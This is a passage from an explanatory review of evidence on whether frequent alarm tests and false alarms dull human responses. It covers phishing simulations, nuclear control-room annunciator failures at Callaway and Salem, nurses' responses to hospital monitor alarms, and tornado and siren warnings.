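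Matt Linton, who wrote the post, also says there is no evidence that the tests lead to fewer successful attacks, as quoted by Slashdot (2024). He adds that tests needn't set the security team against everyone else. According to The Register (2024), he wants employers to teach people openly how to recognise a phishing email and report it quickly.

The results on warning labels support Google's preference for better engineering, but its comparison with fire drills is weaker. Fire safety has not settled on announced drills as clearly as Google suggests, since the accreditor of American hospitals and New Jersey's fire code still call for drills at unexpected times. A fire drill can also concentrate on getting people out because everyone hears the bell, whereas a phishing email is meant to look ordinary. People who know that an email is an exercise get no practice in becoming suspicious. An announced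 drill can teach them where the reporting button is, but it can't measure how many would have been fooled.

Defenders of the tests reply that employers often run them badly. In *Phake phishing phundamental or pholly*, the security company Sophos, which has a commercial interest in the question, objects to tests that play on money worries or job security and to punishing people who fail. It warns that employers who do these things lose their staff's trust and make them resentful. Lain's company had a similar problem with a planned fake email in the style of a fraudster posing as the chief executive, which it cancelled after the email caused confusion.

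A follow-up by Lain's group, *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), gives some support to both sides. It found that tests with training helped because they regularly reminded people that phishing exists, though hardly anyone read the training material. According to Ho and colleagues, people in the same study did just as well if they got an email warning of consequences for failing future tests. If a reminder is what helps, an employer might be able to provide it without a training page, and perhaps without deceiving anyone. None of these trials compared deceptive tests with the kind of announced drill that Linton recommends. In *Beyond the Click* (2026), Dawkins and Haney still describe the value of phishing tests as hotly debated.

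### What live work adds to the laboratory

In live trials, feedback does surprisingly little when people can ignore it. Most laboratory studies of phishing training found that it worked, and in one such study volunteers spent 15 minutes on the material. Employees with other work to do close the training page. Airport screeners can't avoid their feedback as easily, because it appears on the screen they are already watching and they have to inspect the bag again.

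Unlike one-hour experiments, live trials also last long enough for people to lose interest. Over months or years of blind tests, screeners did not catch fewer fakes and office staff did not stop reporting them. This is good evidence that people don't become desensitised to the tests, but weaker evidence about how they respond to real threats, especially if they can tell the two apart.

A live trial with an untested group would help to fill that gap, but regulations make one hard to run. Many countries require threat image projection, and Google has to run phishing tests whether or not it thinks they work. An organisation might have to persuade its regulator that the tests may not work before it could leave a random half of its staff untested for a year.

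## Nuclear and chemical plants: operating rules, inspections and surveys

In a nuclear control room, planned work sets off alarms on the same panel that warns of real faults, and whoever does the work tells the crew beforehand. Unlike airport screeners, operators therefore know which signals are tests, and they can hear many alarms in a shift that they have good reason to ignore. Operating rules set out how they should treat these alarms, and inspectors' reports describe what some crews did when the alarm system itself failed. These records have no comparison groups, but they cover trained people running real reactors.

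### How a control-room alarm works

A control room has hundreds of alarms, which the nuclear industry calls annunciators. Each has a small labelled window on a panel. According to the NRC training manual, a horn sounds and the window flashes when a measurement, such as a pressure, passes a preset limit. The operator presses one button to silence the horn and another to acknowledge the alarm, which stops the flashing. The window stays lit while the condition lasts.

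Each alarm has a written procedure that lists its possible causes and the action to take. *SSF Annunciator Response*, a set of these procedures, has an entry for a transformer alarm that sounds when high pressure opens a relief device. To confirm the alarm, the operator looks for a red light on the transformer's own panel. If the alarm is valid, the operator notifies the system dispatcher.

The panel doesn't show why a measurement has passed its limit. At the Callaway plant in Missouri, electrical contacts around the plant triggered the alarms by opening or closing. A technician who moved one of these contacts during a test would light the same window and sound the same horn as a real fault, so the crew could tell the two apart only if they had been warned about the test.

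Operators can also miss a real alarm when one window covers several conditions. *Near-Term Improvements for Nuclear Power Plant Control Room Annunciator Systems* (Rankin, Duvernoy and colleagues, 1983), written for the NRC, describes a feature called reflash that makes a lit window flash again when a second condition arises. Without reflash, a test could light a shared window and leave the panel unable to show a real fault in the same group.

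Operators also have a test button that checks whether the lights flash and the horn sounds, but not whether a signal from the plant would reach them.

### What the crew does with an expected alarm

The typical rules in the NRC manual require less of the operator when an alarm is expected, or is a known nuisance, than when it comes without warning:

| Step | Expected alarm | Unexpected alarm | Known nuisance alarm |
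|---|---|---|---|
| Silence the horn | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tell the supervisor | Say that it was expected, the first time only | Report it and have the supervisor repeat it back | First time only |
| Check for other new alarms | Yes | Yes | Yes, with particular care |
| Acknowledge it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Follow the written procedure | Not if the crew has already reviewed it | Yes, even if the alarm has cleared | First time only |

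When a crew expects an alarm during a job, they go through the alarm's procedure at the briefing beforehand and decide whether it will require any action. The operator can then skip the procedure when the alarm sounds.

A new alarm stands out because it flashes. If an operator acknowledges a whole panel before looking at it, a real alarm may stop flashing along with the expected one and look like any other lit window.

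This check catches a real alarm in a different window, but not a real fault behind the expected alarm. Suppose the pressure really does rise while technicians are testing the transformer alarm. The operator sees the expected window, finds no others and acknowledges it. The procedure would have sent someone to look at the red light, but the crew reviewed the procedure that morning and has no reason to open it again.

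A real fault should rarely occur by chance while a job is keeping its alarm lit. If the job keeps the alarm lit for two hours, and the alarm has a real cause once a year on average, the two will coincide in about one job in 4,400. The chance is higher if the work can cause the fault, as it easily can when technicians are handling the equipment. Crews could reduce the risk by checking one other instrument even when they skip the written procedure.

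The NRC warns that operators tend to blame a new alarm on a known nuisance alarm, but it gives no figures to support this. An expected alarm could mislead them in the same way, because they would also have a ready explanation the next time the horn sounds.

The NRC lists maintenance among the causes of nuisance alarms, so a long maintenance job can turn an expected alarm into a nuisance. If the crew can't get rid of a nuisance alarm quickly, the NRC advises disabling it. This removes the distraction but also the warning, so the crew may have to send someone to read the instrument locally at set intervals. Someone also has to remember to restore the alarm.

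Operators also receive many alarms that are normal for the conditions. After an automatic reactor shutdown, so many can arrive that the usual routine is suspended until the crew can keep up. Operators still acknowledge each alarm and judge its importance, but they don't have to report the expected ones. They need to pick out the few that suggest a safety system has failed.

Rankin and colleagues report that investigators of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania concluded that the constant horns and flashing windows had distracted the operators and made the accident harder to diagnose. They also cite another evaluation, which found the alarms of little use for the first 150 minutes.

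These problems also occur outside nuclear power. Rankin and colleagues also visited a chemical processing plant, liquefied natural gas plants and a coal-fired power station. They cite reviews of the nuclear, natural gas and aerospace industries that found too many nuisance alarms and too much unnecessary information, especially in emergencies. They advise designers to reduce nuisance alarms without blocking valid ones, and to help operators monitor the plant without encouraging them to rely too heavily on the alarms.

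### Callaway: a dead system that looked half alive

Operators who rely on alarms also rely on silence to mean that nothing is wrong. The NRC's *Callaway Loss of Annunciators Event* (1992) describes a night when the loss of annunciators made that silence unreliable.

At 6.40 pm on 16 October 1992, with the reactor at full power, about 76 alarm windows lit up at once. The operators checked the plant and found nothing wrong. One of them had seen this before and recognised it as a failed power supply. He also suspected that some of the dark windows had stopped working, and he was right: 193 alarms had failed in all. But the notes for the next shift didn't mention that dark windows might not be working.

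Technicians replaced the power supply just before 1 am. As they removed their temporary wiring, a short circuit blew the fuses on all four supplies that powered the alarm contacts around the plant. Every alarm in the control room stopped working, and about 360 of the 683 windows lit up.

The crew thought the lit windows had failed and the dark ones still worked. The technicians reasoned some power must be getting through. They had discussed a written caution that losing all four supplies called for an alert, the second-lowest of the four levels of nuclear emergency in the United States. But they told the shift supervisor only that they had blown some fuses, and he didn't ask which ones. Two operators questioned the decision not to declare an alert, but their supervisors persuaded them.

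This resembles the mistake that the NRC manual warns about. The crew already had an explanation for strange behaviour on the panel, and applied it to a new and much larger failure. The operators might have investigated more carefully if the 360 windows had lit up when no repair was under way.

At 1.56 am the technicians replaced the fuses and the lit windows cleared. The operators then pressed the lamp-test buttons on every panel and saw nothing wrong, and the supervisor signed off the repair. But 163 alarms were still not working, and the crew knew of problems with only five. The whole system was not working again until 7.37 that evening, 25 hours after the first failure. Engineers who reviewed the plant's data two days later were the first to realise that every alarm had been out for 56 minutes.

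Some of the crew's reactions were sensible. The operators checked other instruments after each failure and walked along the panels more often, and the supervisor ruled out any change in power. But nobody brought in extra operators to watch the instruments. The crew also carried on releasing liquid radioactive waste and tested valves on the turbine.

The plant computer, which lists alarms separately from the panel, produced many false alarms during the failure, including one that a safety pump was locked out. The operators stopped trusting it, and the inspectors found that they had ignored some of its alarms. This looks like a cry-wolf effect that developed within hours, during a repair. The operators had good reason to distrust the list, but they would have found it hard to recognise a real alarm on it.

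The reactor stayed within its safety limits throughout, so no accident resulted. The NRC blamed poor communication, poor work, too little knowledge of the alarm system and a complacent failure to ask questions. The power supplies had failed 12 times in the previous nine years, but the inspectors didn't link the complacency to familiarity with these failures. The one operator known to have learned from an earlier failure gave the most accurate diagnosis.

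### Salem: silence with no sign of failure

Operators at Callaway had at least some odd lights to investigate. Two months later, on 13 December 1992, the overhead alarms at Salem Unit 2 in New Jersey stopped changing.

The plant had recently installed a computerised alarm system with 35 microprocessors. According to the NRC's *Improper Integration of Software into Operating Practices* (1993), an operator tried to check the system's status from a workstation while a switch was in the wrong position. The operator mistyped a command and entered a different valid one that needed more input. While the computer waited for that input, no new alarms reached the panel.

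The reactor was at full power. About 90 minutes later, a separate alarm printer recorded a change, and an operator noticed that the matching window hadn't lit up. The crew restored the alarms within two minutes.

The NRC (1993) found that the system gave no indication when it failed, that operators had not been trained to check it routinely, and that the plant had no procedure for responding to a loss of alarms. As at Callaway, the event had no safety consequences, but the inspectors warned that the hidden failure could have delayed the crew's response to a real problem.

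Crews are more cautious when they know their alarms have failed. *Loss of Annunciator and Computer System Events* (Ibarra, 1993), a review by an NRC engineer, describes two examples. At Palo Verde Unit 3 in May 1992, an electrician dropped a live wire and disabled the alarm panel. The operators reduced power to 70 per cent and kept it there until they trusted the repaired systems enough to shut the reactor down. At Nine Mile Point Unit 2 in 1991, an electrical fault shut down the reactor and disabled the alarms and the display of control-rod positions. The shutdown had worked, but the operators acted as though it might have failed.

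This parallels, in industry, the online experiment in which people bought more protection after their forecasts had missed extreme weather. It also explains why a hidden alarm failure is worse than a visible one, because a crew that knows it has no alarms can look at the instruments instead.

### Whether a routine test would have found the fault

The crew at Callaway ran a lamp test, which misled them because it checked only the bulbs and nobody had taught the operators that this was not enough. A functional test, in which someone creates a signal in the plant and waits for the alarm, would have exposed the problem. The operators ran one the following afternoon with some local equipment, and the alarms failed to appear.

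The crew would not have had to test every window to find a fault. Since 163 of the 683 alarms were not working, a functional test of ten windows chosen at random would have had about a 93 per cent chance of finding at least one of them. Testing five would have had about a 74 per cent chance.

The failure at Salem 2 would have been harder to catch, because even a nightly functional test would have had only about a 6 per cent chance of falling within a 90-minute failure. An automatic check that runs every few minutes and warns the crew only when it finds a fault would be better at catching this kind of failure. It would also add no routine alarms for operators to get used to.

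According to the Laka Foundation's *Salem Unit 1 Loss of Control Room Annunciators*, a copy of the official event description, operators discovered during a planned nightly test on 4 October 1995 that the alarm panel had stopped responding. They restored the alarms within about an hour. The reactor was shut down at the time, with no fuel in it.

After finding the fault, the operators still did not know how bad it was. The plant's rules required an alert if more than 75 per cent of the overhead alarms were out for 15 minutes, unless this was part of a scheduled test or maintenance job with precautions in place. The NRC objected in its *Notice of Violation* that the tests didn't let operators work out whether they had reached that level. The crew recognised at about 11.12 pm that the basic condition for an alert existed, but did not declare one until 1.38 am.

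A random sample could help here too. If exactly 75 per cent of the alarms were not working, all ten windows in a sample would fail only about 6 per cent of the time, so ten failures out of ten would be good evidence that at least 75 per cent had failed. The crew would have to choose windows from across the panel, because alarms that share a power supply tend to fail together.

The NRC (1996) reported that the plant's own investigators identified unacceptable performance in the 1995 failure but did not address its underlying causes. A separate review board at the plant had to address them.

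The timing of a test can matter as much as its frequency. At Indian Point Unit 3 in New York, a technician reinstalled software in a backup safety system on 8 July 1992 and accidentally removed a 40-second delay. In some conditions, this would have stopped emergency water pumps from starting automatically. A routine six-monthly test found the mistake on 31 December, 176 days later. A proper test straight after the work would have found it the same day.

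People working on the equipment also caused the failures at Callaway, Salem 2 and Palo Verde. Plants could therefore catch many faults by testing after each repair or software change, without sounding alarms more often in weeks when no such work is done.

Expected alarms can serve as tests. If the crew knows that a job should set off an alarm and none sounds, something is wrong with either the job or the alarm. The NRC manual's instruction to stop and get help when equipment responds unexpectedly should also apply to a missing alarm. Ticking off each expected alarm as it sounds lets the crew check the system without setting off extra alarms, and gives operators a reason to pay attention to the expected ones.

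### What each extra test buys

Ibarra counted 110 substantial losses of alarms or plant computers at American reactors between January 1985 and March 1993, or about 0.14 per reactor per year. Alarm failures of known length averaged about two hours. On those figures, a reactor is without one of these systems for an average of about 17 minutes a year.

But that average comes mostly from failures that somebody noticed. Suppose instead that every failure stayed hidden until the next functional test, on average for half the interval between tests:

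| Functional test | Average time hidden | Hours lost per reactor per year |
|---|---|---|
| Every three months | 46 days | 151 |
| Weekly | 3.5 days | 11.6 |
| Nightly | 12 hours | 1.7 |

Moving from quarterly to weekly tests adds 48 tests a year and saves about 139 hours, or nearly three hours per extra test. Moving from weekly to nightly tests adds another 313 tests but saves only about ten hours, or two minutes per extra test, and the crew hears many more alarms that don't signal a real problem. If nightly tests cause any desensitisation, a plant might do better with weekly tests and an automatic check.

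The true failure rate may be higher than 0.14. Only 20 of the 110 cases appeared in the formal event reports that plants send to the NRC, and Ibarra found signs that alarms failed more often than those reports indicated. A higher rate would increase the benefit of each test proportionally, but that benefit would still shrink as tests became more frequent.

Ibarra also estimated how dangerous these failures are. American reactors shut down automatically about twice a year each, and in 800 reactor-years four of those shutdowns, or one in 400, coincided with a loss of alarms. If operators without alarms were twice as likely to make an error that damaged the reactor core, the overall risk from automatic shutdowns would rise by only 0.25 per cent.

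| Event | Share that coincides with a loss of alarms | Rise in that risk if errors double without alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic shutdown | 1 in 400 | 0.25% |
| Loss of outside electricity | 1 in 40 | 2.5% |
| Loss of reactor coolant | 1 in 32,000 | 0.003% |

The figure for outside electricity is higher because the same power failure can disable the alarms. For coolant accidents, Ibarra assumed the two events were unrelated.

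Even a small amount of desensitisation could add more risk than alarm failures do, because a failed alarm system affects the crew for a few hours, whereas a testing programme affects it all year. If frequent tests made a serious error just 1 per cent more likely during every automatic shutdown, the risk from shutdowns would rise by 1 per cent. That is four times the small increase Ibarra calculated for alarm failures, even with the chance of error doubled.

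The comparison probably overstates the danger after a shutdown. Operators then rely more on safety instruments and emergency procedures than on the alarm panel, so a weaker response to alarms might make little difference. Alarms matter more in normal running, when they prompt operators to correct a small problem before it grows. Ibarra reviewed 319 shutdown reports from 1991 and 1992 and found no case in which a failed alarm window had left operators unaware of such a problem and so led to a shutdown.

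Ibarra's risk estimates also leave out reactors that are already shut down for refuelling or repairs. More than half of the alarm failures occurred at shutdown or low power. Many automatic safety systems may be off at such times, so operators have to act themselves. Maintenance is also heavier, which probably means more of the alarms are ones operators expect. If testing does make operators slower to respond, the harm is likely to be greatest during shutdown, which the estimates don't cover.

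### Practice on the simulator

Control-room crews train on full-scale simulators, where instructors can make alarms fail without disturbing a real reactor. Callaway's crews had practised for a loss of alarms the year before they had a real one, in an exercise prompted by the events at Nine Mile Point. In the exercise, the horn and lights failed on four sections of the panel, other faults followed, and the operators had to deduce from their instruments that the alarms had failed.

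The NRC judged that the exercise had not prepared the operators, because its alarms went dead, whereas hundreds lit up in the real failure. Nobody had taught the operators that a failed alarm could be either lit or dark, and the simulator couldn't reproduce a total loss of the main panel's alarms.

This limits the argument that drills strengthen a response through practice. People may learn to recognise the example in the drill rather than the problem it represents, much as the students who searched for letters improved mainly at finding the one in their test images. A plant could vary the exercise so that alarms go dark, light up or freeze with no visible change in different drills.

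Salem's operators did better in a simulator demonstration after the 1992 failure, responding well to several events without the overhead alarms. This suggests that trained crews can manage with their other instruments, at least when they expect something to happen. It doesn't show how quickly they would have noticed the same events on an ordinary evening, while trusting a panel that had stopped working.

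### Measuring the response

In December 1992, the NRC's commissioners asked their staff whether any method could calculate how much alarms affect operators' performance. The staff replied the following June that they knew of none in use. Ibarra's estimates therefore rest on assumed error rates, such as a doubling, rather than on measurements of operators. Inspectors at Callaway and Salem reconstructed what crews did on particular days, but did not compare crews that had heard many test alarms with crews that had heard few.

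A plant could use its own records to compare how quickly operators acknowledge unexpected alarms in weeks with heavy testing and in quiet weeks. The plant computer already records when alarms occur, but it would also need to log each press of the acknowledge button. Engineers would have to compare similar alarms under similar conditions, since weeks with heavy testing also bring more work and interruptions.

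The time taken to press the button would be a poor measure on its own, because an operator who has silenced thirty expected alarms in a shift may become very quick at it while looking less carefully at the panel. It would be better to time the first action in the alarm's procedure, such as checking the red light on the transformer, and to count how often operators missed a second alarm that arrived with an expected one.

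Instructors could test this more cleanly in a simulator by giving half the crews a shift full of expected alarms and the other half a quiet one, then introducing the same real fault for both. In some runs the fault should set off a different alarm, and in others only an alarm the crew was expecting. Comparing the two types of run would show whether checking for other alarms is enough, or whether operators also need to confirm the cause of the expected one.

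## Field studies of sirens, fire alarms and hospital monitors

Nobody seems to have timed how control-room operators respond to a real fault after weeks of expected alarms, but hospital researchers have done something close to this with nurses. A bedside monitor sounds whenever a patient's heart rate, breathing or blood oxygen passes a set limit. For nearly all of these alarms, the patient needs no treatment. Some are false, for example because the patient moved and disturbed a sensor, and others are accurate but unimportant.

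A nurse down the corridor can't tell a useless hospital monitor alarm from a vital one without going to look. The useless alarms aren't deliberate tests, but they show what might happen if a building ran a great many tests without labelling them.

### Filming nurses

Bonafide, Lin and colleagues (2015), in *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time*, placed up to six cameras in each patient's room at a children's hospital. They filmed 36 nurses for 210 hours, with half of the sessions in intensive care and half on a general ward, and recorded 5,070 alarms. From the video, they judged that 87 per cent of the alarms about a patient's condition in intensive care and 99 per cent of those on the ward needed no action.

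When a potentially critical alarm sounded while no nurse or doctor was in the room, they then timed how long the nurse took to walk in or look through a window or door. For each alarm, they also counted how many unhelpful alarms the same patient's equipment had produced in the previous two hours.

| Unit | Unhelpful alarms in previous two hours | Alarms timed | Minutes until nurses had answered half | Minutes until they had answered three-quarters |
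|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care | 0–29 | 70 | 1.6 | 8.0 |
| Intensive care | 30–79 | 122 | 6.3 | 17.8 |
| Intensive care | 80 or more | 27 | 16.0 | 28.4 |
| Ward | 0–29 | 159 | 9.8 | 17.8 |
| Ward | 30–79 | 211 | 11.6 | 22.4 |
| Ward | 80 or more | 58 | 8.3 | 57.6 |

In intensive care, the typical response took ten times as long after 80 or more unhelpful alarms as after fewer than 30. This is what we would expect if unhelpful alarms desensitised staff.

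With 80 or more unhelpful alarms, ward nurses' median response time was slightly shorter than in the quietest group, but they took nearly an hour or longer to answer a quarter of the alarms. Dulled reactions should slow every response, whereas these nurses seem to have kept answering some alarms promptly while leaving others. However, the 58 alarms may have come from so few patients that one or two patients produced the pattern.

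Bonafide and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to the response times. In both units, the lowest group differed significantly from each of the other two, but the middle and highest groups did not differ significantly from each other. This is fairly good evidence that nurses responded more slowly to patients with many unhelpful alarms, and weaker evidence that each further increase in alarms slowed them more.

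The study was too small to adjust for how busy the nurses were or how ill their patients were, and either could explain the result. Slow responses could also lead to more unhelpful alarms, since a loose sensor keeps setting off the alarm until someone fixes it. Being filmed probably matters less, since only four of the 36 nurses said it had made them respond faster.

Nurses on the ward also had little information about the alarms. Most alarms sent a text message to the nurse's phone with only the room number and the word "monitor".

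### A larger study and a different answer

The same research group filmed another 100 patients and 38 nurses in 2014 and 2015, this time with enough data to adjust for other causes of slow responses. According to Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017), 50 of the 11,745 alarms needed action, or about one in 235. After adjustment, the number of unhelpful alarms in the previous two hours made no difference to response time.

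Other things did:

| | Faster response | Slower response |
|---|---|---|
| Type of alarm | Lethal heart rhythm: 1.2 minutes | Anything else: 10.4 minutes |
| Patients per nurse | One: 3.5 minutes | Two or more: 10.6 minutes |
| Nurse's experience | Under a year: 4.4 minutes | A year or more: 8.8 minutes |
| An earlier alarm from this patient needed treatment | Yes: 5.5 minutes | No: 10.7 minutes |
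| Family in the room | No: 6.3 minutes | Yes: 11.7 minutes |
| Time in the shift | Second hour: 6.1 minutes | Eighth hour: 14.1 minutes |

Most of these differences make sense if nurses estimate the chance that an alarm matters. A parent at the bedside will call out if a child turns blue, and a patient who needed help an hour ago may need it again. Nurses responded to alarms that needed action in less than a minute on average, according to the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?* The hospital concludes that its nurses were very good at predicting which alarms would be important.

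That conclusion rests on at most 50 alarms, and the way researchers classify alarms may make nurses look faster than they were. In the 2015 study, an alarm counted as needing action if it led to treatment or a consultation. If a child's oxygen fell for five minutes and recovered before anyone came, there would be nothing left to treat, so the alarm might not count. To allow for this, the researchers also included alarms that should have led to action, but they had to judge that from the video. If the later study used the same definition, it may have classified some real alarms that nurses answered slowly as unhelpful.

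The larger study is better evidence than the smaller one, and it suggests that workload explained much of the earlier result. Unhelpful alarms could still be partly responsible for slow responses, because two hours is a short time and nurses may already have slowed down before filming began. A nurse who has spent three years learning that only one alarm in 235 matters won't learn much from another 50 unhelpful ones, and habituation tends to happen early and then level off.

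Two of the other results fit this explanation. Nurses in their first year responded twice as fast as the rest, and response times grew by about 15 per cent with each hour of the shift. But experienced nurses may be better at judging which alarms can wait, and nurses get tired over a shift regardless of how many alarms they hear. A nuclear plant that compared its crews' responses in busy and quiet weeks might find no difference even if years of test alarms had slowed everyone down in both.

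*Nurse Responses to Physiologic Monitor Alarms on a General Pediatric Unit* (2019) also found that nurses on a general children's ward relied on clinical details and the wider situation to decide how to respond to an alarm. Few of their responses led to treatment.

### What nurses say about alarms

Most research on alarm fatigue, the usual name for desensitisation to alarms in hospitals, doesn't measure response times. *Alarm fatigue in healthcare* (Michels, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 32 publications and found that questionnaires were the most common way of measuring alarm fatigue. Only six used observation or direct measurement. Researchers disagreed about whether experience made alarm fatigue better or worse, and about whether it affected men or women more.

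Researchers had not agreed on a definition of alarm fatigue, so Michels and colleagues proposed one: a phenomenon in which repeated alarms lead to sensory overload, emotional strain and reduced responsiveness. This definition is harder to use in testing whether alarms slow people down, because it already names repeated alarms as the cause. A nurse who ignores an alarm because she has four patients and no time would look much the same on a questionnaire as one who has stopped caring about alarms.

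The newest review has a similar limitation. In *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses*, Bråberg, Vesterlund and colleagues (2026) reviewed 13 articles and excluded none for poor quality. In one, 93 per cent of nurses said alarm fatigue led to alarms being silenced or ignored. In another, most nurses described feeling indifferent when alarms kept repeating. Nurses also reported paying less attention during visiting hours, which agrees with the slower responses the cameras recorded when family were in the room.

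Intensive care nurses' own reports are good evidence that constant alarms make them miserable, but weaker evidence about how quickly they respond. People judge their own reaction times poorly, and nurses may blame the alarms for delays caused by staffing.

Bråberg and colleagues also describe a case in which staff switched off a patient's alarms after an operation and nobody switched them back on. The patient stopped breathing properly and died. People who are tired of an alarm may disable it, and response times don't capture this harm because a disabled alarm doesn't sound.

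### Staged alarms on working wards

Real emergencies are rare and differ from one another, so some hospitals now stage them. This lets them run a blind test on a working ward with the same emergency each time.

Researchers ran an early series of tests in the emergency department of a large academic hospital between 2010 and 2012. They marked an empty treatment room as occupied on the department's computer system, plugged a signal generator into the room's monitor and displayed a dangerous heart rhythm for three minutes. Staff detected one of the first 20 episodes.

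The reasons were mostly practical rather than psychological. Two of the four computers that ran the system wouldn't start, and keyboards were missing. Non-clinical workers near the central displays sometimes muted alarms without telling anyone. Staff as a whole had given up on the system.

Over the next 17 months, the researchers repaired the equipment, put large screens where nurses worked and adjusted the alarm limits. Staff then detected 11 of 20 staged episodes, including eight of the ten episodes of ventricular tachycardia, a fast, life-threatening heart rhythm. Yet during those last two weeks, 124 of the live system's 127 ventricular tachycardia alarms were false. Evidently, people can still respond to an alarm that is wrong 98 per cent of the time if they can see and hear it.

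The staged episodes may also have helped. The first two people to respond to each one got a gift certificate, and the researchers ran a middle round of ten episodes partly to get staff used to the system. Some nurses may have started watching the screens hoping for a reward, much as sonar operators looked at their displays for longer when researchers added artificial targets. Because so many things changed at once, the results can't show how much of the improvement came from the tests rather than from working keyboards.

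Segall, Joines and colleagues (2022), in *Effect of Remote Cardiac Monitoring System Design on Response Time*, staged dangerous heart rhythms in six units at three hospitals. They timed 128 responses on the units and another 62 by the staff who watch monitors from a central station. Nurses who felt busier took longer to respond, which supports the view that workload explains the results of the first filmed study. Responses were faster when the central station was on the same unit as the patients. They were also faster when a go-between passed the message from the central station to the nurse, perhaps because the go-between could find someone who was free.

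Experience made no difference in these tests, but in the filmed study new nurses responded twice as fast as experienced ones. This may be because a lethal rhythm clearly needs an immediate response, and experienced nurses are slower only when they think an alarm can wait.

Researchers at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia developed a test that is harder to recognise. *Protocol for a new method to measure physiologic monitor alarm responsiveness* (Luo, McLoone and colleagues, 2020) describes how the hospital's own equipment sends a critical alarm to a nurse's phone. The alarm appears to come from one of the nurse's actual patients, and observers discreetly time the nurse's response.

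AHRQ PSNet's *Observing sources of system resilience using in situ alarm simulations* (2023) describes 59 simulated alarms that a team staged between December 2019 and May 2022, each reporting dangerously low oxygen. It lists four things that helped staff respond: a second notification, teamwork, a monitor visible from outside the room or at a central station, and someone already at the bedside. Most of these help even if the first nurse ignores the phone alert. A ward can therefore keep responding well while individual nurses become less responsive, and a test that times only the first person to arrive won't detect the change.

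The staged alarms were part of a larger project at the same hospital to make alarms more informative. *Pediatric Patient Safety Learning Laboratory to Reengineer Continuous Physiologic Monitoring Systems*, a summary by the US government's healthcare research agency (AHRQ), reports that the project cut alarm notifications from 27.4 to 21.6 per occupied bed per day and that the response to alarms improved by 59 per cent.

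The improvement probably owed less to the quieter wards than to the hospital's other changes, which were sending alarm messages to smartphones, training staff and changing its policies on monitoring. If one alarm in 235 needed action to begin with, removing 21 per cent of the alarms, all of them useless, would raise the share that needed action from about 0.43 to 0.54 per cent, a difference too small for a nurse to notice.

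Hospitals can stage alarms like this with little risk of making staff trust alarms less, because one extra alarm every few months adds very little to the more than 20 notifications per bed per day. For the same reason, the staged alarms show little about the effects of testing. The researchers used them to measure how well a ward responded, and didn't check whether nurses who had been through one responded differently to the next real emergency.

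### Tornado warnings and deaths

Nurses can usually check a hospital alarm by walking down a corridor, but people who hear a tornado warning may have only a few minutes to get to shelter. About three-quarters of US tornado warnings are false alarms.

Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, examined whether false alarms lead to more deaths and injuries. The share of tornado warnings that prove false varies across the United States, so they compared casualties from tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 in areas with higher and lower shares, using a statistical model to control for other differences. When the share of false alarms was one standard deviation higher, a tornado killed 12 to 29 per cent more people than expected and injured 14 to 32 per cent more.

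Simmons and Sutter also estimated that a fall over the period in the national share of tornado warnings that were false alarms had reduced deaths by 4 to 11 per cent. They found that accepting more false alarms in order to warn of more tornadoes would not reduce casualties, because the extra false alarms would lead to roughly as many casualties as the extra warnings prevented.

This is the only field evidence here that links false alarms to deaths. It doesn't show what anyone did when the warning came, and an unmeasured difference between areas could explain the link. For example, storms that are hard to forecast may produce both more false alarms and vaguer warnings, and people might die because a warning was vague rather than because they had stopped believing warnings.

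Surveys suggest that false alarms do not make people less likely to respond to warnings. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) surveyed more than 4,000 people in the southeastern United States. According to Nautilus, respondents were very bad at estimating how often warnings were false, and those in areas with many false alarms were among the most likely to seek shelter. A 2015 review found that much of the research on hurricanes, tornadoes and floods had detected no cry-wolf effect in what households believed or did.

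The two kinds of study may conflict less than they seem to, because a small change in behaviour can produce a large change in deaths. Suppose that one person in five fails to take shelter and is ten times as likely to die as someone who does. Deaths would rise by 12 per cent if the share who don't shelter rose from 20 to only about 24 per cent, and by 29 per cent if that share rose to about 29 per cent. A survey could easily miss a change of four percentage points among differences between towns in housing, age or recent storms.

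People also answer surveys from memory or say what they would do, and most know that they ought to take shelter. Places with many false alarms may also have many real tornadoes, and people who have seen a tornado damage a neighbour's house have a strong reason to take shelter. A simple comparison of survey answers would therefore mix the effect of false alarms with the effect of living somewhere dangerous, whereas Simmons and Sutter adjusted for other differences between places.

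It is unclear, though, how false alarms could lead to deaths among people who don't know how common they are. The students who matched their responses to an alarm's reliability had a good idea of how reliable it was. Perhaps people remember a few wasted trips to the basement without knowing how many there were. Official figures also differ from people's experience. If a tornado touches down at the far end of a county, the warning counts as correct, but most of the people who took shelter saw nothing happen.

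Neither side of this dispute studied tests, which disrupt people's lives much less than sheltering for an evening from a tornado that never comes. Even the higher estimate of deaths is therefore weak evidence of how much harm monthly siren tests do.

### Sirens that sound on a schedule

Hawaii has tested its sirens every month for decades. In *Tsunami Warnings*, Gregg and colleagues (2007) surveyed residents and found that most knew about the tests and how often they took place, but only 13 per cent understood what the siren meant. People who had lived in Hawaii for longer did not consistently understand it better.

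This study examined siren tests, but it measured people's understanding rather than their response speed. It had no comparison group without tests, so it can't show that the tests caused the confusion. It does show that people can hear a test hundreds of times and still not know what to do. People learn from a monthly tone what the siren sounds like and when to expect it, but they have to learn how to respond in some other way.

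People may also respond to a siren in the wrong way. On Maui, which has 80 siren towers, a long tone means that people should check the radio or television for information and move inland or to higher ground. Officials did not sound the sirens during the 2023 wildfires, partly because they feared that people would head into the hills and towards danger. They relied on phone notifications, which many people never received. Monthly tests had kept the sirens familiar, but officials still couldn't count on people to respond correctly to a fire.

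People can also learn something from the silence of a siren they know. When Hawaii's emergency agency mistakenly sent a missile alert to phones in 2018, many people listened for the sirens and heard none. They could draw a conclusion from this only because they knew the sirens existed, presumably partly from the tests.

Residents of Carnation, the Washington town with the weekly dam siren, learn a simpler rule as children. They should ignore the siren at noon on Wednesday and head for higher ground if it sounds at any other time. They would have at most an hour before the water arrived. After the first false alarm in 2020, which lasted more than 40 minutes, many people headed for higher ground.

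By the eighth false alarm in four years, some residents would no longer respond immediately. One told Nautilus that she would now wait to see if an alarm was real, but would probably still feel a rush of panic. Habituation should have weakened that fear, yet the sound still frightens her so much that she leaves town to avoid the tests. Her account suggests that the false alarms changed her behaviour by making her distrust the siren, and that hearing it every Wednesday did not dull her reaction.

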